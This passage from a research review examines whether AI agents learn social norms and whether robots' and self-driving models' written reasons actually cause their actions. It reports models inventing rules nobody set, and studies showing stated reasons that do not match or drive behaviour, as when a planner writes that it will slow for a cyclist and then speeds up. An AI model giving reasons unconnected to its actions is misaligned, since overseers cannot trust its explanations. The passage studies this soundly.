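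Language models also infer norms that don't exist. Li and colleagues classified the individual rules in the models' final beliefs and found that 43% of Opus 5's were spurious. In one case, Opus 5 correctly worked out the shape of a queue but added rules about the route to the exit and areas to stay out of. An invented rule lowers joint success only if it prevents the newcomer from reaching its goals or leads it into a real violation. The measure can therefore miss rules that would be a nuisance in a home, such as one that makes a robot avoid half the kitchen.

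An agent can pick up an invented rule by copying whatever everyone else does. To test whether GPT-5.6 Sol did this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which it had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every step. The model kept its perfect score on six norms but did worse on the other two, which banned the use of a particular door. In one of these cases, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the ban.

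Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found much more copying. In their experiment, a newcomer joins other language models in debating difficult exam questions. The others share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they answer "No response." Newcomers with a record of earlier debates mostly failed to find the norm. An added component that looked for norms helped considerably, but the better the newcomer followed the norm, the more it also copied the quirks of individual debaters.

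Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and introduced quirks that used up many of them, such as writing a sonnet before answering, so copying the quirks left fewer words for everything else. The newcomer followed the norm less and answered fewer questions correctly, although it could have dropped the quirks and kept the norm. With the best-performing model in the norm-finding component, both scores fell by more than half. Young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

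The two results don't necessarily conflict. A red X marks one move at the moment it happens, whereas "No response" applies to a whole message, so the newcomer has to work out which feature caused it. The models were also different. Li and colleagues chose norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered and measured whether it broke them. A newcomer that copied the pauses would usually still have had a perfect score.

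### Whether training or newer models close the gap

Li and colleagues tried to teach the skill to a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The most successful version learned both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Its accuracy on held-out questions about other agents' moves rose from 53.4% to 83.6%, but its joint success in the full test rose only from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes). It still hardly changed its beliefs after watching others. Judging a single move from a prepared history is apparently a different skill from collecting the evidence and acting on it over 200 steps, though a larger model might transfer more of what it learned to the full test.

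Stronger models than Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have appeared since these tests, and progress on a related benchmark suggests that they may do much better. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) puts an agent in unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Frontier models scored under 1% at its launch in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100%.

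Such scores depend heavily on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in an adapted set-up that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

NormGym also limits what a model can remember, so a different set-up might raise models' scores there too, or change their ranking. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI reversed the puzzle-game ranking of the two models that do best on NormGym by using a newer programming interface and two extra settings.

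Even so, the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 mostly reward models for learning from what happens to them, which they already do in NormGym. A player can try a move to see what it does. In a community, trying a forbidden action is itself a violation, so it would be better to learn by watching how others behave and what they punish, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

### What an arbitrary norm leaves untested

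NormGym's norms are arbitrary, which makes it a good test of learning but prevents it from testing whether an agent understands why a norm exists. Moving only on even-numbered turns serves no purpose in the café, so nothing that happens there could defeat a purpose or justify an exception. Most of the four signs of understanding set out earlier therefore do not apply. An agent could score 100% by treating the norm as a fact about when red crosses appear.

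Many real norms exist for a reason that may stop applying. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles. The sign may no longer matter once the emergency is over, and a driver who knows why it is there can work this out. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that people can reason about what a norm is for and adapt it to new circumstances, and they accept that their own agents cannot.

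Köster and colleagues describe a useful norm that its followers generally can't explain. Some groups in Latin America add a handful of ash when they cook maize. The ash lets the body absorb more niacin, which helps prevent pellagra, a potentially fatal disease, but the cooks say only that adding it is their tradition. Limestone has the same effect, but a cook who knew only the tradition couldn't tell that it could replace the ash.

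## Whether a robot's stated reasons produce its actions

Some robots output a fluent reason for every movement, but the reason may have nothing to do with how they chose the movement. If the kitchen robot displayed "the bowl is plastic, so I will take it off the stove", its owner might trust it with her other bowls. Her trust would be justified only if the robot met Davidson's condition that the reason caused the action. Researchers can test this by changing the text of the reason, or the scene it describes, and measuring whether the robot's action changes.

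### A program that looked up its own goals

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at MIT between 1968 and 1970, was one of the first programs to answer questions about why it acted, and it could hardly get the answers wrong. It moved blocks around a simulated table in response to typed English. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), Winograd wrote that it had "a simple model of its own mentality" and could discuss its plans as well as carry them out.

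In a dialogue reproduced in *SHRDLU the Robot*, a user asks for a stack that includes both red blocks, and SHRDLU moves a green pyramid off one of them to build it. Later the user asks why it picked up the pyramid, and keeps asking why after each answer. SHRDLU replies that it did so to get rid of the pyramid, then to clear off the red cube, then to put that cube on a large green one, and finally to build the stack. Like the descriptions of Anscombe's man at the pump, each answer gives the reason for the one before.

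According to the notes in *WINOGRAD'S SHRDLU*, the program answered "why?" questions about its actions from its tree of subgoals. SHRDLU broke a request into goals and those into smaller goals, and each "why?" took it one level up the tree. The same goals had produced the actions, such as moving a pyramid, so its explanations were true by construction. They were also shallow, because the top goal was the user's request and SHRDLU had no information about why anyone would want a stack of blocks.

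A VLA has no such tree. It produces a justification by predicting likely words from its training examples, and it may produce the movement in some other way.

### Writing out the reasoning before each movement

In embodied chain-of-thought, a method Michał Zawalski and colleagues introduced in 2024, a robot's model writes text that describes the scene and justifies a move before it outputs the action. According to *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model restates the task, writes a plan, picks the current subtask, describes the next movement in words and lists what it sees. Because this text comes before the action in the same sequence, the model can use it much as it uses the instruction.

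Ordinary robot recordings contain no reasons, so developers have other models write them. Duan and colleagues used one model to describe the scenes and another to write reasoning for successful demonstrations. In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a large model to annotate the moments when the gripper opened or closed, and a smaller one to fill in the rest. The robot therefore learns to imitate a model's guess at why a person moved the arm that way, and it can copy both the guess and the movement without connecting them.

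In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves a policy's performance and faithful if it reflects the process that selects the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to describe stoves might improve a robot's vision, and therefore its movements, even if the robot never uses the descriptions to choose its actions.

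### What a faithful chain of reasons would look like

Much of the evidence comes from self-driving cars, which also use VLAs. In Foutter and colleagues' scheme, the policy takes an observation (o) and writes a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre from a fixed list (z₃), such as "lane keeping" or "turn right". It then outputs a path (a) as a series of points. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, the justification for changing lanes might be that the next lane is clear and the centre line is dashed, so the car may cross it.

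They define faithfulness by what happens when an experimenter overwrites step k with some other text z′:

p(a | do(z_k = z′), o, z_<k) = E[p(a | z_K)].

The left side is the probability of each path after the overwrite. On the right, the policy generates the remaining steps from z′, and the path depends only on the last step, z_K. So if someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, even though the camera image originally led it to stay in its lane.

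Taken literally, this requirement is one that no competent driver could meet. The words "turn right" don't specify how sharp the bend is, so a car that planned its path from those words alone would soon leave the road. A more reasonable requirement is that the text determines which manoeuvre the car makes, and the camera helps determine how it makes it.

Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions generally impractical as a training target, so they check for consistency instead. They judge whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. They prove that a faithful policy would always pass these five checks if the judge were perfect.

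However, an unfaithful policy can also pass all five checks. Suppose a car slows at every junction and has learned to output "slowing for the pedestrian" whenever one is in view. It would pass, but it would have slowed down even if no pedestrian had been there.

### Better driving without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues first examined whether reasoning and driving improve together. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model from NVIDIA, on 200 samples. One version had learned by imitation, and the other had been trained further with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the reasoning texts from the two versions differed in substance and whether each text fitted the scene.

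The further training improved the car's sideways position most reliably when it also improved the reasoning. But the position also improved when neither version's reasoning fitted the scene, and when the annotator preferred the earlier version's reasoning. When the two versions gave similar reasoning, the car's progress along the road improved about equally whether or not that reasoning fitted the scene.

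The training must therefore have improved the driving partly through something other than better text. The text may still affect the driving, since a policy could use its reasoning and also get better at steering. Foutter and colleagues also split 200 samples into many small groups, and they call their result inconclusive.

They then trained a planner to be consistent. Their critic, Pinocchio, is a small image-and-text model that estimates the probability c that one step fits another. It learned from labels by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. The planner's reward was

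−(path error) + Σ log c,

plus a term for keeping to the format. The logarithm makes clear contradictions expensive. A pair of steps that Pinocchio rates 90% likely to be consistent costs the planner 0.1, and a pair it rates at 10% costs 2.3.

The table compares planners trained on scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The last three columns come from a separate test with edited images. All figures except the path error are percentages.

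| Planner | Average path error | All checks passed | Text responds to hazard | Path responds to hazard | Both, and linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7 | – | – | – |
| Rewarded for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 4.5 |
| Rewarded for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5 | 9.1 | 21.2 | 4.5 |
| Rewarded by Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4 | 18.2 | 31.8 | 7.6 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | – | – | 16.9 | 15.4 | 4.6 |

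Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points compared with training for accuracy alone, but it also raised path error by about 4%. The gain in consistency may be somewhat inflated because Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final test. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the planner could still compute its path without using the text. They also tried a reward based on swapping in other reasoning, which is closer to their own definition of faithfulness. It left consistency at 43.9%, but consistency doesn't measure faithfulness, so this result doesn't show whether the planner became more faithful.

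The fallen-tree example could be tested by removing the tree and checking whether the car stays in its lane. Foutter and colleagues instead used Gemini to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 ordinary scenes, and checked whether the text and the path both changed in response. In one scene with a cyclist, the planner rewarded for accurate paths output text about slowing down and then sped up, while the Pinocchio planner braked.

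Foutter and colleagues describe the Pinocchio planner's overall score as 1.6 times Alpamayo's, but the percentages correspond to five scenes for Pinocchio and three for Alpamayo. If Pinocchio's text and path had responded to hazards independently, both would have responded in about four scenes by chance. The test is therefore weak evidence that the stated reasons produced the braking. It more clearly shows that all of these planners usually failed to respond properly to the hazards.

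### Cutting the reasoning short

Duan and colleagues measure faithfulness without changing any words. They stop the model after i steps of its reasoning, make it output an action A_i at once, and compare this with the action A that it outputs after all the steps:

AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁.

The distance between the two actions is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers that make them up. The researchers interpret a large distance as a sign of faithfulness, because the action must depend on the steps that the model didn't get to write.

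A large distance shows that the missing text affects the action, but the effect may have little to do with what the text means. A half-finished chain is an unusual input and could disrupt the policy, just as a blank instruction disrupted π0. Duan and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect this, because the distance was notably small when the model wrote no reasoning at all. They suggest this is because they built the model from OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning. If so, the model can act normally with all of its reasoning or none of it, and interrupting the reasoning partway changes the action more.

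A small distance is also ambiguous, because the model may be ignoring its reasoning or the steps it has already written may have settled the action. If the third step is "move down to the bowl", a later list of visible objects adds little. The measure also treats all the numbers alike, although a small change in the one that controls the gripper could determine whether the robot drops the bowl.

Fast ECoT shows that a robot's performance can improve while its reasoning becomes less faithful. The original method needs about five seconds per action on a consumer graphics card. Fast ECoT cuts this to 0.7 seconds by reusing earlier reasoning and updating it in the background. This version raised average success on LIBERO from 70.3% to 77.5%, but generally scored lower on the paper's measure of faithfulness. The robot also acts without waiting for its latest reasoning, so a reason shown on the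 screen may have come too late to influence the movement beside it. This often matters little, because on average only 8.4% of the plan changes from one step to the next, but it would matter if the owner had just lit the stove.

### Rewriting the reasons a car gives

A more direct test is to change what the text means and keep everything else the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They deleted the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed the decision in it. For example, they changed "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" to an instruction to nudge right because of a truck on the left.

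Any change of wording can disturb a network a little, so they also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. To put the results on a common scale, the table gives each effect as a percentage of how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. ORION's results come from a different set of scenes.

| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
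|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having some text than on what it meant. This isn't surprising for ORION, whose planner receives an internal signal instead of the written text. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three changes of decision. Manalu and colleagues stress that even its largest response was under a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, but that is a demanding comparison. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the path about two metres more than paraphrasing did, which is over half the width of a lane.

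Deleting the reasoning written by the driving model Alpamayo-1.5 changed the car's path no more than paraphrasing it did. Wrong reasoning can divert the car, but the car drives much the same without any reasoning, presumably because the cameras already supply the information it needs. So when the reasoning is right, it is hard to say that it produced the path.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the cars went the way their unedited text indicated. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. The check may understate how often Alpamayo's path matches its text, because it is based only on which side the path ends on. A car that nudges left around a truck, as its text indicated, will still end up on the right if the road bends right.

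AutoVLA is a real example of consistency without faithfulness. Its stated direction nearly always matches its path, yet changing the stated decision has little effect on the path. Something else probably determines both, perhaps the driving instruction the model receives.

A further experiment removed the object that a model had given as its reason. The new reasoning never mentioned the missing object, but the path didn't always follow the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated manoeuvre changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while its path stayed about the same. The paper doesn't report how common such cases are. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) also found that reasons for incompatible manoeuvres left Alpamayo-1.5's path unchanged, but tested this in only one scene.

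Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that Alpamayo-1.5's stated reasons affect its driving, in *When Reasoning Helps Action*. They steered the model's reasoning towards correct statements as it wrote them, and left the rest of the policy unchanged. The share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult simulated drives, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The model wrote more than twice as many statements about braking, and the total slowing that followed them nearly tripled. Only the text had changed, so it must have influenced the driving, on average for the better.

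### Two opposite results from one robot

The same researchers had no such success with DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm policy that writes out its reasoning before every ten movements. Steering raised the accuracy of its statements about what it was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the robot's task success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%. In 100 further episodes, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. It also succeeded 91% of the time when the researchers reversed its stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release". None of these differences was statistically significant.

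Karnik and colleagues report that the gripper followed only 9.0% of stated intentions to grasp or release. This figure probably overstates the problem, because in 76.1% of cases the gripper hardly moved, and the robot may still have been on its way to the object. But when the gripper did move, it moved in the stated direction only 37.5% of the time.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same robot. They tested it on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, and swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both. They ran each combination 600 times:

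| Instruction | Reasoning | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3 |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5 |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5 |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3 |

In the last row, only the reasoning still identified the right task, and it raised success by 47.8 percentage points. The reasoning therefore has a large effect on this robot when nothing else identifies the goal. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would almost make up for the wrong instruction, leaving success 5 to 15 points below normal, but it stayed 38 points below.

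The difference in design explains much of the disagreement. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct and included suites in which the scene already reveals the task, so the robot could usually do without its reasoning. Trinh and colleagues also found that wrong names did much less damage in those suites, between 3 and 6 points. But their average over all four suites, about 8 points, is still slightly too large to fit Karnik and colleagues' results. The two studies also differed in how they disturbed the scenes and edited the text, which may account for the rest.

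Trinh and colleagues' result is more about targets than reasons. A robot that goes to the stove because its reasoning names the stove is using the text as a second instruction. To test whether a justification affects the action, an experimenter would have to change "the bowl is plastic" to "the bowl is steel" and let the model choose its action again. The experimenter couldn't leave "move the bowl" in the reasoning, because even a faithful robot should then move the bowl.

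Yin and colleagues, who built DeepThinkVLA, tried to make its reasoning affect its actions. When they limited how the robot's joints could move, the success rate of a version trained only by imitation fell by 32.0 points, about as much as that of a model without reasoning. After reinforcement learning, it fell by 24.4 points, or 27.7 with the reasoning masked. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the reasoning relevant to action. But the reward depended only on success and correct formatting, so the robot was not rewarded for acting as its text described.

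Other developers enforce the match more directly. *Do What You Say* (2025) notes that a robot's written plan is often right while its movements fail to carry it out. As Karnik and colleagues describe the remedy, the system generates several possible actions and selects one that follows the plan. Because of this separate check, the plan does help cause the movement. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) instead rewards agreement among the stated intention, the movement and its predicted consequence, a consistency check like Pinocchio's.

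### When written reasoning helps a robot and when it gets in the way

An owner who cares only about results may not mind if a robot's stated reasons don't produce its actions, as long as the reasoning makes the robot better at its job. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) tested which kinds of reasoning text improve performance. The researchers labelled 978,743 recordings, about 2,600 hours of robot activity, and compared the kinds of text on VLABench, a simulated test that requires some common sense.

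The text that helped the model most was about how to move, and the text closest to a reason had little effect by itself. Without any written reasoning, the model succeeded 19.0% of the time. Describing the next movement in words added 4.1 points, and predicting the path through the image added 4.8. Stating the goal lowered success by 1.2 points, and a field labelled "reasoning" lowered it by 1.0. Combining that field with the movement description raised the gain from 4.1 to 5.2 points. All the fields together added 8.2.

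Inaccurate text could make a model perform worse. Automatic labels for the positions of the gripper and the objects often jumped between nearly identical frames. After pretraining on such labels, adding either gripper or object positions lowered success by about six points. Leaving out the reasoning in a random share of the training examples reduced the drop to about one point. Even so, adding more labelled recordings eventually made the model worse, because it had to write its reasoning before each action and mistakes in the text carried over into the movement. Yin and colleagues found a related problem when they made a model produce both text and movements one token at a time. Its success on LIBERO fell from 85.5% to 81.3%.

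*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* presents ERVLA, a policy that learns from written reasoning but doesn't have to write any when it acts. It succeeded in 86.9% of tasks on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of the LIBERO benchmark, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without the reasoning. On real robots, it beat π0.5 by 42% to 31% when the instruction described an object indirectly, such as "put away the object that is not a fruit".

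ERVLA's reasoning is functional, but in normal use ERVLA produces no text that anyone could check for faithfulness. Its training may have taught it to respond to reasons, or may just have given it better internal representations of objects and movements. If a developer switched its text output back on and asked it to explain a movement it had made without text, the explanation wouldn't be part of what had produced that movement.

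### People misreport their reasons too

A defender of these robots could reply that people also give reasons that didn't produce their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned its position when asked to explain the choice. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

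People who misreport why they did something may still have acted for a reason, so a robot's inaccurate explanation doesn't prove that it acted without one. The kitchen robot might move the bowl because the bowl is plastic but give an irrelevant explanation about tidiness. An experimenter could test this without relying on the explanation, by giving the robot a steel bowl and seeing whether it still moves it.

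Even if people also sometimes misreport their reasons, the robot's text is still not reliable evidence, and the owner has grounds to check both. The comparison with the shoppers is also too generous to robots. The shoppers were explaining a choice they had already made between identical things, while embodied chain-of-thought comes before the action and includes what the robot is about to do. A fairer comparison is a person announcing a plan. A driver who says "I'm braking for the cyclist" and then speeds up has done something much stranger than misremember a motive, and few people would trust her to drive them again.

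People also face social pressure to make their actions match their explanations. If someone promises to leave the lodger's drawer alone, the household can hold her to it, so she has a motive to keep her word. Most robots have no comparable mechanism, although selecting actions that follow the written plan is a simple substitute. Developers can also run the same robot through the same scene again with one sentence changed, so they have less excuse than people do for not knowing whether stated reasons affect actions.

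## Experiments that vary the reason or teach it

A tester who swaps the plastic bowl for a steel one can learn about the kitchen robot's reasons without relying on its explanations. Psychologists developed such tests for rats, which can't explain themselves. Other researchers have given agents the reason for an instruction or rule and checked whether this helps them in new situations.

### Making the goal worthless

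The psychologist Anthony Dickinson set out the classic test in a 1985 paper, *Actions and habits*. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters remove the lever and put the rat off the food, for example by making it ill after it eats some. Then they put the lever back. A rat that had been pressing to get the food should now press less, while one that had been pressing out of habit should carry on. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) explain in *Doing the right thing for the right reason* that purposive actions, unlike habits, stop when their outcome loses its value.

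During the final stage, the lever delivers no food, so the rat can't learn by tasting that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. It has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever brings food and that the food makes it ill. In the experiments Dickinson reviewed, rats with moderate training pressed less, while rats with far more training kept pressing. Robots that learn by imitation also repeat the same few movements many times, so they might end up like the heavily trained rats, although a network may not form habits the way a rat does.

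Switching off a burner to test a robot's intention also changes the camera image. Dickinson's design avoids this problem because the rat's lever looks the same as before. A tester could copy the design by telling the robot, in another room, that the gas company has cut off the supply for the day. If the robot then leaves the bowl on the stove, in a kitchen that looks the same as usual, nothing in the camera image can explain the difference. The tester should also try a sentence about the water supply, to check whether any announcement would change the robot's behavior. A VLA that receives only the current images and instruction would fail this test because it can't remember the announcement, so the test suits a robot with a planner that remembers what people tell it.

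### Raising the cost of helping

Mao and colleagues wanted to tell whether an agent that helps does so for the right reason. Their example is someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a potential date. The organisers could send the date to work elsewhere, or make the shifts longer, and see whether the volunteer still turns up. Even a sincere volunteer will quit eventually, but she should put up with more than someone who came for another reason.

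They built a simulated version with two agents, one tall and one short, that live on fruit. The tall agent can reach and digest all the fruit but can't tell red from yellow. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and fails 70% of the time when it tries to pick from a shrub. The researchers counted it as help when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked it and dropped it, and the short agent ate it. To make the tall agent miss meals by helping, they put the red and yellow fruit at opposite ends of the map with a desert between them. The tall agent can't eat while it crosses the desert, so it misses more meals when the desert is wider.

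The tall agent learned from a reward that penalised it for being better off than its companion:

r′_tall = r_tall − β max(r̃_tall − r̃_short, 0).

Here r_tall is the reward for fruit the tall agent has just eaten. Each r̃ is a running total of an agent's recent rewards, which shrinks by 2.5% at every step, so a fruit counts about half as much after 27 steps. Suppose the tall agent's total is 6 and the short agent's is 2. With β = 0.75, the tall agent loses 3 points at that step. With β = 0.5 it loses 2, and with β = 0.25 it loses 1. It loses nothing if the short agent's total is higher.

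Mao and colleagues trained one tall agent with each of these three values, using deserts up to 15 units wide. They then froze the networks, though the agents could still adjust by using their memory of what had happened so far, and tested them on widths from 0 to 20, including some they had not seen in training. As the desert widened, the agent with β = 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with β = 0.5, and the one with β = 0.25 stopped helping altogether.

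The researchers drew no conclusion about the agents' moral reasoning from this because they hadn't run a necessary control. An agent might keep crossing the desert because it is slow to change any behaviour when the penalty for it rises. To rule this out, they would have to raise the penalty for a morally neutral action and show that the agent stops doing it. They doubted that their agents would pass. They thought that if they removed the short agent, the tall one probably wouldn't understand the difference or act differently. If it kept picking fruit for an absent companion, it would clearly not be doing so to help.

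The ranking still supports the method somewhat. Mao and colleagues had set the agents' motives themselves, so they knew which agent should help most, and the test ranked the three correctly. But there was only one agent for each value of β, so the order may be partly due to chance.

The formula may also supply the wrong reason. It makes the tall agent dislike being ahead, which isn't the same as wanting its companion to eat. If the tall agent's own total fell to 2, the penalty would vanish, but the short agent would be as hungry as before, and an agent that cared about it would still have a reason to help. A tester could separate these motives by varying the tall agent's total.

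More persistence isn't always better either, because the downsides of persisting are also reasons. A robot that left a child unattended for an hour to rescue a plastic bowl would be very persistent, but it wouldn't show a good grasp of reasons. A robot that responds to reasons has to give up at a sensible point.

### How a purpose changes what an instruction means

An agent can also use a reason to work out what someone is asking for. The linguist Barbara Di Eugenio gave the example "cut the square in half to create two triangles". Any straight line through the centre cuts a square in half, so "cut the square in half" allows infinitely many cuts. The purpose clause, "to create two triangles", leaves only the two diagonals. If the purpose were to create two rectangles, both diagonals would be wrong.

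Di Eugenio belonged to the AnimNL project (Animation from Natural Language) at the University of Pennsylvania, which made animated human figures carry out written instructions. In *Doing What You're Told*, Webber, Badler and colleagues (1992) reported that they could not decide how a figure should act, or even move, without considering what the action was for. They therefore attached a purpose to every action, so that a figure grasped an urn in order to carry it. The planner could also look one step ahead. If a figure had to pick up a can on its left and then crush it, but could crush things only in its right hand, the planner could make the figure pick up the can with that hand.

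A figure could also use the purpose of an instruction to work out where to look. Webber and colleagues compared "Go into the kitchen to get me the coffee urn" with "Go into the kitchen and wash out the coffee urn". For the first, the program looked up a stored plan for getting something, which began with going to where the object is. Going into the kitchen would be part of that plan only if the urn was there, so the program assumed it was. If the figure couldn't see an urn on arrival, he would search the cupboards. The stored plan for washing required him to be where the washing materials are, so the program assumed only that these were in the kitchen, and the urn could be in the room he was about to leave.

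Recipes show the same effect. Someone who reads "mix the flour, butter and water" doesn't know how thick the mixture should be unless she knows the next step. She needs a dough if she will knead it, but something softer if she will spread it over blueberries, and she can add water until it is right.

AnimNL made more use of purposes than the route follower MARCO did, but its designers had to write the plans that connected each action to a purpose. Most of these purposes were only to enable the next step or fulfil the user's request. If someone asked for an urn of coffee when a full one was already beside them, nothing in this design would lead the figure to point that out.

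### An agent that asks why

*Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) describes Instructo-Soar, a program that tries to derive an explanation for each instruction. It controls a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks, buttons, a magnet and a light. When an instructor gives it a step towards a goal, the program simulates the step and what it predicts will follow. If the simulation reaches the goal, the chain of effects explains why the step works. The program then saves a rule containing only the conditions that the chain depended on.

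Huffman and Laird illustrate the benefit with a robot that someone teaches to hold an office door open by dropping a red block beside it. If the robot only memorised the instruction, it would look for a red block every time. But the block works because it is heavy enough to hold the door, so a robot that can explain this should learn to fetch anything it can lift that weighs more than, say, five pounds. One example is enough because the explanation depends on the object's weight, not on its colour or even on its being a block. A VLA trained by imitation would need recordings with many different objects to learn that the colour doesn't matter.

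Often the program knows too little to complete an explanation. It then chooses among four responses according to the kind of instruction it has received:

- **It waits.** While it is learning to pick up a block, it can't explain the first steps because it doesn't yet know what "pick up" is supposed to achieve. It memorises them and explains them after the lesson.
- **It guesses the missing fact.** Told "To turn on the light, push the red button", it infers that the button controls the light and asks the instructor to confirm this. The guess is reasonable because, as Huffman and Laird report, Di Eugenio had found that the action in a purpose clause is expected to bring about the goal in 95% of natural examples.
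- **It asks for more instruction.**
- **It gives up on explaining** and guesses a rule from simple cues, such as which objects are connected with the goal. These rules are worse. One for picking up blocks applied to blocks too large for the gripper, and to nothing but blocks.

When the instructor says "Never grasp green blocks", the program simulates grasping one, finds nothing wrong and requests an explanation. If the instructor answers "Trust me", the program learns only to avoid holding green blocks. If he answers "Green blocks are explosive", it can complete the explanation, because it already has the knowledge that touching explosives may set them off, and it learns to avoid grasping anything explosive. When the instructor later mentions that blue blocks are explosive, it avoids grasping those too, although nobody has given it a rule about them.

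The rule is the same in both conversations, but only the one that includes the reason leads to the right behaviour with blue blocks, so this comparison isolates what a reason adds. The reason produces the behaviour by construction, as SHRDLU's goals did. However, the designers had to supply the knowledge the robot needed to act on the reason, and they gave it perfect perception of its surroundings.

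The program could also add to its knowledge but not correct it. If someone made the green blocks safe, it would presumably go on avoiding them. Someone who understood the rule in Hills's sense would conclude both that the blue blocks are dangerous and that the defused green ones aren't. An instructor could also get the program to close its gripper on an explosive block by leading it through the separate movements of a grasp without using the word. Only then would it recognise the danger and let go. It learned from this not to close the gripper there again, but with a real explosive that would be too late.

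### Corrections that leave the reason out

People usually correct a robot with a few words and expect it to work out the rest. In *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, Appelgren and Lascarides (2019) built an agent that infers a rule from such a correction. The agent has to stack ten blocks in a tower that obeys rules it hasn't been told, and it starts without knowing any colour words. When it makes a mistake, a simulated teacher points and says something like "No, put red blocks on blue blocks".

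The sentence may mean either that every red block must sit on a blue one or that every blue block must have a red one on top. The agent can often tell which by asking what was wrong with its last move. If the teacher points at the tower and the top two blocks are red on green, the agent has broken only the first rule. If they are green on blue, it has broken only the second.

The agent is still learning the colours, so it works with probabilities. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability to the top block being red and a 30% probability to the one below being blue. The first rule explains the correction only if the top block is red and the one below isn't blue, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The second explains it only if the top block isn't red and the one below is blue, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Dividing 0.56 by the total of 0.62 gives a 90% probability that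 the teacher meant the first rule. The probability that the top block is red also rises to 90%, so a single correction helps the agent learn both the rule and the word.

Across 50 towers in each of four tasks, this agent made fewer mistakes than one that used only the teacher's "no" and pointing. The advantage was especially clear when three rules all mentioned red, because the agent could reuse what it had learned about the word.

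Appelgren and Lascarides' agent works out why the teacher objected, but not why the rule exists. Appelgren and Lascarides had in mind warehouse instructions, such as wrapping a vase because it is fragile, but used colours as a simpler stand-in for properties like weight and fragility. The colour rules have no purpose in this task, so the agent couldn't learn when an exception would make sense.

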